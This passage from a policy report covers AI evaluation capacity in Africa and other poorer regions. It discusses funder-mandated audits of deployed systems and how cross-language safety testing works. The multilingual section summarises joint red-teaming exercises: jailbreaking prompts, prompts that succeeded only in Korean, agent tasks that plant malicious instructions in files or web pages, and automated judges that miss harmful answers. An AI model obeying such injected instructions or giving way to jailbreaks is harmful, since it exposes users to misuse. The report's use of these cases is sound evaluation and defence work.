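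Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly built into the definitions. They reply that the cases still show that design authority alone never raised independence above partial, but the definitions guarantee that result. A better test would measure independence separately, for example by counting how often teams tested later models, changed their plans at a provider's request, or published results that a provider disliked.

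Adan and colleagues also depart from their own rule that company credits give partial infrastructure authority. They give that rating to Lelapa AI, which used Microsoft credits, but code the infrastructure of Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as external, even though these projects also used company credits. Dependence on closed models could be a reason, although these teams tested open models too. If the three counted as partial, they would move to constrained independence. Dependent innovation would then contain only two projects, a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark and a Rwandan review of AI in universities, neither of which ran a model.

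Besides those two, the Spanish ultrasound study and an American study of medical models had no African evaluators whose independence could be rated, which leaves eight of the twelve projects. Two of the eight are Kenya's roles in the joint exercises, so the two bodies of evidence overlap. Adan and colleagues also don't compare these projects with similar ones elsewhere, and a Canadian university team with no connection to Africa might depend on the same credits. They describe their result as a documented pattern, not a statistical one, and plan to study evaluators in rich countries.

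Public reports may also leave out some of what members did. Adan and colleagues say that "not documented" means unreported, not absent, and that Canada and possibly Kenya may have specialised by agreement. Canada's case weakens the argument more than they acknowledge, because its institute has a substantial budget and could presumably run an open-weight model. If so, the fact that a member didn't run models in a joint exercise is poor evidence that it couldn't.

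The study is still useful as a description. It shows that African teams often depend on temporary resources, and that a country can take on a larger role in joint tests without any public evidence that it can test alone. It does not establish how much this dependence has changed what anyone tested or published.

### Specialising or sharing control

Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to models and computing power, and lead at least one strand, including its measures and scoring. They want access terms to be written down and to run for several years, and participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build. Beyond these exercises, they want international bodies to fund permanent African institutions with their own computing power, instead of a series of projects. They judge that Kenya's role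 in the July exercise met none of their conditions fully.

The opposing case is that specialisation is efficient. When Singapore runs every language on one platform, the results are easier to compare. If ten institutes used ten set-ups, a poor score in Kiswahili might come from the software. Kenya's scarce contribution is people who know Kiswahili and local fraud, and they can't grade answers while configuring servers. Seah and colleagues say the members split the cybersecurity analysis "for efficient division of resources", but do not say why only some members ran models.

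Members can also influence a test without running it. After feedback on the February exercise, Singapore kept the automated judge's verdicts out of the main grading sheet so they would not sway the human graders. Australia and France proposed extra measures in July. Adan and colleagues probably understate this kind of influence by focusing on formal roles.

Specialisation works less well when a country needs a test its partners have not planned. Kenya's health regulator might have a week to check a new version of the Kiswahili chatbot, with no joint exercise under way. It would need enough control to run a modest test by itself, but not an equal share in every international test.

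This suggests starting with the cheaper remedies. The right to publish and reuse costs very little, and direct access to an open-weight model need not cost much. Several years of access to closed models would cost more and require the developers' agreement. Having every member lead a strand could make tests worse. The July exercise had nine participants and two strands, and nine strands would probably have meant smaller tests and less experienced leaders. Singapore and Britain have led parts of all three exercises. Next time, they could let another member lead a strand and lend that member staff, which would build experience without dividing the test into more strands.

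Reuse has already gone further than Adan and colleagues suggest. They write that the records of the February exercise do not show that Kenya has a right to repeat it, but Vij and colleagues say the data sets and measures are publicly available through Moonshot, and both models were open-weight.

### A test that Kenya could run alone

Kenya's institute could therefore try to repeat part of that exercise. It would run the Kiswahili versions of the 699 prompts on Gemma 2, one of the two models, and publish its own grades without asking Singapore. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual precision, so one large data-centre GPU should be enough. Finishing in a few weeks would suggest that the institute's earlier role reflected a division of labour more than a lack of capacity. If it failed, donors could use the cause, such as having no GPU or no engineer,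 to decide what to pay for first.

An exact repeat would show only whether Kenya controls the infrastructure. To show whether it also has authority over the design, the institute could replace one of the five categories of harm with one it chose itself, perhaps dangerous medical advice, and write the scoring rules. Repeating the test on a new model a year later would show whether the institute could sustain the work. None of these steps would show whether Kenya could test a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

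To learn why members took the roles they did, researchers could ask whether anyone offered Kenya and Canada the chance to run models, whether they declined, and who chose the types of harm. They could also ask the teams behind the African projects whether they had ever dropped a question for fear of losing credits. Adan and colleagues plan to interview both groups. Officials may be reluctant to criticise partners they hope to work with again, so planning documents from the exercises would be a valuable check on their answers. If Kenya turned down an offer to run models because its staff preferred to write fraud tasks, the joint exercises would be much weaker evidence of a control gap, but the African projects would still have credits that run out.

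## Making funders and buyers require audits of systems in use

Computing power and model access don't help much if nobody has asked for an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, see this lack of demand as the main reason so few people examine the AI systems that governments and charities in poorer countries already use. They argue that auditors will train and gain experience once somebody with leverage requires audits and pays for them. They mainly have in mind the development banks, aid agencies and foundations that fund many of these systems.

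The argument's authors would benefit from its adoption because they write for Eticas, an auditing group founded in Barcelona. Eticas's non-profit arm published the paper, and its commercial arm sells audits. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They disclose these ties, but most of their evidence also comes from Eticas's own work, so it needs to be checked against evidence from others.

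They do not expect AI safety institutes to fill the gap, because the institutes focus on the most advanced models and have no duty to examine systems already in use, such as a welfare system. This is broadly right, although Singapore's institute has published guidance on testing whole systems.

### How many audits exist

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. For comparison, they cite a 2024 inventory by Sebastián Smart that lists 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Their count of audits and assessments includes work by contracted outside firms and fully independent groups, but excludes journalism, advocacy and reviews of whole countries. They name the cases they found but do not explain how they searched, so nobody can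 repeat the count.

| Region | Published audits | Other work they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | A Brazilian hospital alarm called Robot Laura; a model that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina; facial recognition in Buenos Aires, which experts examined for a court | Two unreleased Eticas audits; more than a dozen assessments by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory; an analysis of Colombia's welfare scoring |
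| India | Three academic audits of commercial face or speech recognition | Studies of welfare payments; an Amnesty International audit that failed because the group could not get access |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Caribbean | None | Most of the thirteen light assessments that Eticas did with GIZ, the German development agency |

The totals are hard to reproduce. By the strictest definition there should be ten to fifteen cases, but the table lists six published audits, or eight including the unreleased ones. If GobLab's assessments count, the total is about twenty even without the GIZ work.

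The gap is large on any of these definitions. The three published Latin American audits equal about 1% of the 234 algorithms, and counting GobLab's assessments would raise that to roughly 7%. Some of the 234 may no longer be in use, since the researchers who list such systems often cannot tell. A count of published audits also misses private ones. Eticas alone had two, one of which concerned millions of children.

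### A model that ranks children

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children whose rights might be at risk. The international institution that had funded the model prompted the audit and secured broad access to data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise the findings without naming the country.

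The model scored 3.9 million children, using 280 variables from seven official sources, such as the census and criminal records. Every month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, suggesting alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores. The score predicted entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, although officials described it as a child's risk of harm. The developers had tried five measurable substitutes for harm and chosen the one the model predicted best. A child could suffer serious abuse and still count as a case of no risk if the agency had never noticed them.

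The developers advertised an "area under the curve" of 0.94, meaning that, given one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model scores the first higher 94% of the time. Because the measure always compares one child from each group, it does not, strictly speaking, depend on how common separation is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separation, about 3 in every 1,000 children, inflates it. But a caseworker may misread 0.94 as the chance that an alert is right.

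At the threshold the offices used, the model caught 73% of the children who were separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report how many alerts were correct, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. The model would flag 5,000 children, including 219 of those 300, and miss the other 81. About 4% of its alerts would be correct.

An office that can make only a few visits could still sensibly start with the list, because a flagged child is about fifteen times as likely to be separated as a child picked at random. But the list would be a terrible basis for removing a child from home. The 4% measures how well the model predicts what the agency will do, so some of the other 4,781 flagged children may be in danger without ever entering the programme.

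The audit also found problems that the headline score did not show. The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, from training and testing, but the model scored them anyway. They had also left out indigenous status, yet the model still predicted higher risks for indigenous children. This does not prove bias, since the summary gives no actual separation rates for the two groups, but leaving out the variable made the difference harder to monitor.

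This case only partly supports the argument from demand. A funder wanted an audit and got a competent one, but Eticas still does not know whether the ministry changed anything and assumes the system is running.

### A hospital alarm, and what publication allowed

Robot Laura warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting dangerously ill. It predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, using vital signs such as blood pressure and oxygen levels and details such as age and length of stay. By 2021 it had analysed more than 8.6 million consultations at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned Eticas to audit it, and the IDB says Laura's makers took part voluntarily.

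IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021), the full audit, used 2,874 records that the makers supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. After dropping seven minors, the auditors compared Laura's predictions with what happened to the patients:

| Patients | Predicted deaths that occurred | Deaths that Laura missed |
|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 19 of 28 (68%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Women 18–39 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
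| Men 40–59 | 58 of 102 (57%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |
| Women 40–59 | 48 of 114 (42%) | 4 of 52 (8%) |
| Men 60 and over | 146 of 290 (50%) | 9 of 155 (6%) |
| Women 60 and over | 116 of 256 (45%) | 6 of 122 (5%) |

The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and recommended warning hospital staff. Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeat this as a main finding. The counts don't support this finding well, because the higher miss rate for these women comes from one death among twelve, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 40%.

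Laura overestimated the risk of death for both young women and young men, and more so for the women. It predicted 28 deaths in each group, but 12 occurred among the women and 20 among the men. The auditors also misread the low share of correct predictions among young women, 39%, as a sign of underestimated risk. A nurse who followed their warning might worry about missed cases when the clearer problem is false alarms.

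Anyone can find this mistake because the IDB published the raw counts. If it had released only a summary, hospitals could not have checked the recommendation.

Other findings look sounder. Laura's screens replaced patients' names with codes but also showed bed numbers, which made patients easier to identify. The auditors recommended logging who uses the system, explaining its error rates to staff, and recalibrating it around the alert cut-off. Their agreement with the bank limited the statistical work to sex and age, and the data did not include race or income. They also tested a 2017 version that the makers were already developing further.

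### Thirteen assessments of younger systems

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and GIZ assessed thirteen systems in Africa and Asia, including a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya, a cashew disease detector in Ghana, and a landslide warning system in Rwanda. The assessments were lighter than audits. Project teams shared their documents, code and data, and Eticas went through the risks with them and local experts.

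Most of the systems were at an early stage, so many fixes were cheap. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended including a better balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any records. For a crop-mapping system in the Indian state of Telangana, they suggested improving how the model handles poor photographs and standardising the farmer surveys.

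A platform giving farming advice in Kenya and India had put a lot of work into accuracy, checking answers against selected questions and having people review sensitive topics. But it had no organised defence against users who type instructions to manipulate the model, and no plan for handling AI incidents. Several organisations supplied its data, models and services, and it was unclear who would be responsible if a farmer got bad advice.

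Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that every assessment found something worth fixing, but a careful reviewer can find something to improve in almost any young project. It would be more informative to know how many teams made the changes and whether farmers or patients were better off, but the paper does not report this. It does describe why a team might not make the changes. Even a team that made all of them would get no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better access to funding.

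### Testing impacts or testing models

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want evaluators to focus more on a system's effects on people and less on model scores, which may not reflect how the system performs in use. Outsiders can often study what happened to users without seeing inside the software. They can also look for people missing from official data, such as migrant children without a national identity number.

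Laura shows why a system's effects matter and why they are hard to measure. If an alert brings a doctor in time and the patient survives, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, so Laura's predictions look worse when the hospital responds well. Researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without Laura to separate useful warnings from mistaken ones. The IDB report cites a small before-and-after study of 60 patients at a hospital in Curitiba. The average response time fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but there was no clear change in how soon patients got antibiotics. The Eticas audits of Laura and the child-welfare model compared predictions with outcomes, and neither reported whether the system had helped anyone.

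Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, advise funders to proceed in four steps:

1. Does the model behave as intended?
2. Do people use the product?
3. Does it change what they know, feel or do?
4. Does it improve their health, income or education compared with not having it?

They warn against asking for the fourth too early. If a pregnancy helpline treats vomiting and blurred vision as normal, nobody needs a randomised trial to know it isn't ready. They also describe a worthwhile trial, in which students in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who used Letrus, an AI tool that comments on essays, scored higher on national writing tests than those who did not. The state then expanded the tool to all its schools.

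For new products, this order seems better than starting with impacts. The company behind the Kiswahili health chatbot could test its dosing answers before launch, check after a few months whether patients come back, and compare clinics with and without the chatbot only if the ministry plans to expand it. But if a system already ranks millions of children, its funder should ask at once what happens to the children it flags and to a sample of those it doesn't.

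### Five clauses for a funding agreement

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose five conditions, which would also work in a loan, a purchase contract or a national budget:

- The recipient must have an independent evaluation. Its depth depends on the system's power over people, it continues from design into use, and the project's main budget pays for it.
- The evaluation looks at effects on people, and draws on affected communities and local experts.
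- The funder adds AI risks to its existing checks on applicants and to its existing evaluations of whether programmes work.
- The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the findings.
- The funder pays for open test materials that work with any company's model.

The publication clause has the best support, because the unreleased child-welfare audit shows what can happen without one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also point to medical trials. After leading journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards, though other changes in research may explain part of that drop.

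The last clause responds to a newer worry about a $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. The partnership offers health and education programmes in poorer countries grants, technical help and credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the services but fear that many projects will come to depend on one company's model and on tests that the same company developed. Test questions that can be put to any model would at least let a clinic compare alternatives when the credits end.

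There is no public sign that any development bank or foundation has adopted one of these conditions since the paper appeared in July 2026, but that was only five months ago, and grant agreements are often private. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year spent specifically on AI for development, and know of none that made independent evaluation binding. Some offer help instead, such as the audit guide and ethical self-assessments in the IDB's toolkit (IDB, 2022).

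The best opportunity may be the current revision of the environmental and social rules that clients of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private companies, must follow. Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* describes it as the first update since 2012. IFC's *Sustainability Framework Update* (2025) schedules public consultation from April 2026 to March 2028, with a first draft planned during that period. More than 100 private banks and 32 export credit agencies also use the rules, according to Inclusive Development International's *A Stronger Sustainability Framework at the International Finance Corporation*. An audit requirement in these rules could cover a company like Laura's. It would probably not cover a ministry's child-welfare model, because loans to governments come under separate World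 Bank rules, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard say never mention AI.

Governments can also require audits when they buy AI systems, without waiting for a donor or a new law. Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* reports that GobLab's 2020 project on fair and transparent algorithms in Chile started with public procurement. A health ministry buying the Kiswahili chatbot could hold back a fifth of the price until an auditor of its choice has published a report. It should also set aside money for a second audit, because the company may change the model a year later.

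### What happened when New York required audits

New York City has tried to create demand for audits by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for bias by sex and race, and to post a summary online. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

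Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite this as fewer than 5% of covered employers, but nobody knows how many of the 391 were covered. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide whether they meet that test, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. A missing report may mean the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result.

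Employers also had a reason not to publish, because evidence of bias could expose them to a federal discrimination case. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Under a common rule of thumb, a group may be facing discrimination if it is selected less than 80% as often as the most-selected group. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 80%, possibly because employers with worse figures did not publish theirs.

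New York City's law on AI hiring tools created some demand for audits. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes the co-founder of a firm that had completed audits for a few dozen software vendors. But Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that only about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024, the city had taken no action against anyone, and some employers had stopped using the tools.

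Enforcement was poor as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state's Comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform. The city department responsible found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the tools.

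New York is rich and has plenty of specialists, so poverty cannot explain these results. A funder could avoid the first problem fairly easily by naming the system in the contract, since it knows which system it is paying for. The second is harder to avoid, because if a city with its own technology office missed most of the faults in its audits, a small foundation or health ministry could too. A busy official would accept the kind of mistaken conclusion that the Laura audit reached about young women. Funders should therefore pay for a second expert to check the auditor's reasoning, at least for systems that affect people's health or liberty.

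### Whether money would be enough

Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa and found weak market incentives for audits, which partly supports the argument from demand.

But Dias also found shortages that a new clause would not fix quickly. The necessary training is too expensive for many people, and one interviewee said that certification bodies lacked the money and staff to take on AI. If the largest funders all required audits next year, most of the work would probably go to firms in rich countries, just as the IDB and GIZ turned to Eticas. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that people in the regions where the systems operate must have the capacity to evaluate them. They treat this as a principle underlying the five conditions, but it would be safer to make it a sixth clause. A funder could require a local organisation to do a fixed share of the audit and keep the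 test materials.

An American privacy law stops companies from giving personal communications, even anonymised ones, to foreign authorities unless a treaty or special agreement allows it. A grant agreement cannot waive that law, so auditors may need to collect their own examples from willing users.

Dias also expects governments to fear retaliation if they regulate foreign AI companies. The EU's AI Act has drawn threats of tariffs and other trade measures, and a country that depends on foreign aid would be much less able to withstand them. Dias infers this from Europe's experience and gives no example of a developing country that suffered retaliation for requiring an audit. The fear could still discourage governments, which is a good reason to work through funders. A condition on one grant is less provocative than a national law, and a supplier that dislikes it can decline the money. But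 development banks can also be pressured, since the United States is the largest shareholder in both the World Bank and the IDB.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint", which fits poorly with their claim that the gap is a funding problem. They mean that governments often lack the people and procedures to act on a system's output. An audit can show that Rwanda's landslide model is accurate, but someone still has to warn the village and evacuate people.

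A development bank could test how much demand for audits achieves on its own by introducing the requirement in stages. If it funded forty AI projects, it could choose twenty at random for audits in the first year and audit the rest two years later. It could count how many local organisations bid for the work, how many faults the projects fixed, and how many reports a second expert judged to be sound. If few local organisations bid even with guaranteed funding, the bank would know it had to pay for training before extending the requirement.

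## Do test results carry over to other languages and countries?

An auditor checking a health chatbot in Tanzania could avoid a lot of work if results from Kenya or Britain still held there. Results may not carry over for three reasons, and translating the test helps only with the first. The model may behave differently in another *language*. The *content* of the test may not fit the country, as with an American bias test that did not cover caste until researchers in India adapted it. Or the *institutions* around the system may differ, so that a mistake somebody corrects in one country does lasting damage in another.

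Most of the evidence is about language, and the Network's joint testing exercises supply a good part of it.

### What the joint exercises found

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test together, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). All three used the same school maths problems and much the same prompting, yet their scores differed by more than five points. After comparing code and transcripts, they traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final number. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

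On a reading test, an American team scored a model at 82.7 and a British team scored the same model at 73.3. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions. So if a British team tests a model in English and a Kenyan team tests it in Kiswahili, a gap of five or even nine points may have nothing to do with language.

The American institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in Swahili and Yoruba. The worked examples in the prompts were always in English, which may have widened the gap.

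The second exercise, which ran until February 2025, tested the effect of language directly. Vij and colleagues report that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, in which a user tries to trick a model into dropping its rules. The institutes tested two models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An automated judge graded the answers, then people who knew each language graded them again, and the institutes used the human grades as the final ones.

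On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's (the report does not identify which is which). Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. But in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably.

On the Kiswahili tests, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in some categories, so a Kenyan buyer would need Kiswahili results for each model, not just an average adjustment for the language. Graders also saw answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question, or answered a different one.

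One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Some other answers were nonsense. When a prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, a model described him as a film star and then switched to English to discuss the actress Reese Witherspoon. Only one native speaker graded the Telugu answers. That grader marked many such answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, but doubted that they would be so harmless in real use.

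In the Malay tests, the models sometimes switched to Indonesian, English or even Japanese. Translation also changed the meaning of some prompts. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it (*menyalin*), which sounds innocent. A model that helped in Malay but refused in English was therefore not necessarily less safe in Malay.

These problems also appeared outside *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text and few datasets. Korean testers found 98 jailbreaking prompts that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

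The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah and colleagues describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which included Kiswahili and Telugu but not Malay. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that either led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction or were easy to carry out carelessly. The two models tested, which the report does not name, were a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one.

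Human graders passed an average of 46% of the larger model's attempts and 23% of the smaller one's. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, than in other languages, but only the larger model did better in English. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% could be off by nearly eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be noise.

An agent that couldn't work its tools could also fail an innocent task and so look unsafe in this exercise. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in failures of execution. In the previous exercise, by contrast, a confused chatbot could look safe.

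### How newer models compare

The named models in these exercises are now more than two years old, and newer ones often do better. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, sent harmful requests to sixteen models in English and several African languages, including Kiswahili. They sorted the answers into harmful ones, refusals, and off-target answers, which usually meant that the model had not understood. These are some of their results, with the African figures averaged over six languages:

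| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of all sixteen | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

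On average, harmful answers were only slightly more common in the African languages than in English, and Opus 4.8 gave fewer of them in the African languages. Off-target answers were more than three times as common as in English. An off-target answer is as useless as a refusal to someone trying to misuse a model, but it puts a patient who reports heavy bleeding at risk.

Results in Kiswahili were better than in most other languages. On 100 requests translated directly from English, the older GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% in English and 9% in Kiswahili. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% in English and none in Kiswahili.

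The gap is much larger for small models. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared models in English and ten African languages, again including Kiswahili, and scored how well each handled safe and unsafe requests on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 in English and 96.7 in the African languages. Google's small Gemma 4 E4B fell from 82.2 to 46.3, and Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B from 76.0 to 32.2. A small model adapted to African languages did better in them than either, at 55.1, but still scored far below its 77.4 in English. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have raised Luna's scores a little, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

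If the Nairobi company behind the Kiswahili chatbot switches from a large commercial model to a small one that it can run cheaply on its own computers, good English test results will give a regulator much less evidence that the chatbot is safe in Kiswahili.

Other studies seem to show a bigger problem. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. But harmful answers don't necessarily rise as much as refusals fall. In TukaBench, refusals fell by 15 percentage points on average, while harmful answers rose by less than two. Confused responses made up the rest of the change.

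Models can also be less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations, mostly the same models at different randomness settings. English was the least safe language in 22 of them. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and the researchers found that very little of this difference came from models failing to understand the requests. Since 20 of the 22 configurations were Grok or DeepSeek models, the pattern seems specific to certain developers' models. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

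Test results in Swahili may not carry over to other African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model would reply in the language of the prompt. The model did so reliably in Swahili, but often failed or switched to English in Oromo and Tigrinya, both spoken in Ethiopia, and in Bambara and Fon, spoken further west.

### Automated judges make mistakes too

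The 2026 scores come mostly from automated judges. An automated judge is itself a test, and like a diagnostic kit it has a *sensitivity*, here the share of unacceptable answers that it flags, and a *specificity*, the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone. The answers it flags are therefore a mixture of correct catches and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

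Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As an illustration, suppose a judge flags 12% of a chatbot's answers as bad in both English and Kiswahili. In English the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, so the true rate is 0.07 / 0.65, or about 10.8%. The judge is less accurate in Kiswahili, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.90, so the true rate is 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. The uncorrected scores would show no difference between the languages, although the chatbot gives bad answers about twice as often in English.

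When the judge is poor, a small error in its measured specificity can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the Kiswahili specificity were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the estimate would fall from 5% to zero; at 0.93, it would rise to nearly 12%. People would have to grade roughly 860 acceptable answers to measure a specificity of 0.90 to within two percentage points. The evaluator might then do better to have people grade the chatbot's answers directly, unless the judge will be used on many later versions of the chatbot.

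Japan's results in the second joint exercise show real errors of this kind. People found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. It raised no false alarms in either case. The judge's verdicts matched people's 90% of the time for the first model and 95% for the second, but it would have reported rates of unacceptable answers of about 10% and 3%, instead of the 20% and 7.5% that people found.

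An evaluator also can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one model holds for another. Applying the sensitivity from the first Japanese test to the second would put the unacceptable rate at 5.4%, still well below 7.5%. The samples are small, so the judge may have been equally accurate in both tests. The graders could also see the judge's verdicts, which might explain why they found no false alarms.

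The same weakness makes the Kiswahili results hard to interpret. In the February exercise, the judge and the Kenyan graders disagreed on at most 5% of answers. In July, when the main grading sheet no longer showed the judges' verdicts, Kiswahili was among the languages with the most disagreement. Across all languages, disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Agents' actions are harder to grade than chatbot answers, which probably explains part of the increase, but the Kenyan graders may also have deferred to the judge in February.

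In many of the judge's errors, the model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. The judge could also miss something obvious to a speaker of the language. One Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded that the model had not refused.

Using newer models as judges has not solved this problem. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 250 answers per language. An older judge, GPT-4.1, matched the majority label 80% of the time in Kiswahili, but only 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did slightly better on average across six languages but worse in Kiswahili, at 75% and 72%.

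Zhang and colleagues report much higher agreement, between 93% and 97%. They had only two labels, safe and unsafe, which makes agreement easier. They also checked just 30 answers in each language and used Google Translate for Swahili. A regulator in Nairobi should probably give more weight to the lower figures.

When most answers are safe, raw agreement makes an automated judge look more reliable than it is, as it does a human team. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, therefore also reports a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. To correct a score, though, an evaluator still needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, measured in the language of the test.

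### When the questions do not fit

Akinode and colleagues also help to separate the effects of content from those of language. They adapted the 100 harmful requests in an American benchmark to African settings. For example, a request about cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. They tested both versions in English and in translation.

All nine models with detailed results gave harmful answers more often to the adapted requests than to the originals, even in English. GPT-5.2 rose from 1% to 7%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 2% to 11%, and DeepSeek 3.2 from 0% to 12%. The models handle English well, so weak language skills can't explain the change. The adapted requests also contained more names and details than the originals, which may account for some of the increase. Still, a test that is translated but not adapted probably makes models look safer than they will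 be in use.

The Indian bias test shows the same problem from the other side. A model could pass the American version in Hindi and still prefer applicants with upper-caste surnames, because no question mentions caste. Someone from outside India might not think to add one. In a challenge run by the Singaporean government, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in language models, and found over 1,000 examples in regional languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, cites this as evidence that cultural weaknesses need their own tests. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

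Sometimes the correct answer depends on the country. One prompt in the joint exercise tested whether a model would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian graders, who handled the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so there was nothing wrong with reproducing the poem there. An evaluator in Kenya would likewise have to check the answer key for every question about law, medicine or public services.

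Local people can check test questions drafted by a language model instead of writing every question themselves. For AfriGuard, a model drafted scenarios for each country, and three people from that country checked whether they were realistic and culturally authentic. Such reviewers are probably better at spotting false details in the scenarios than at noticing topics the scenarios leave out.

### When the institutions differ

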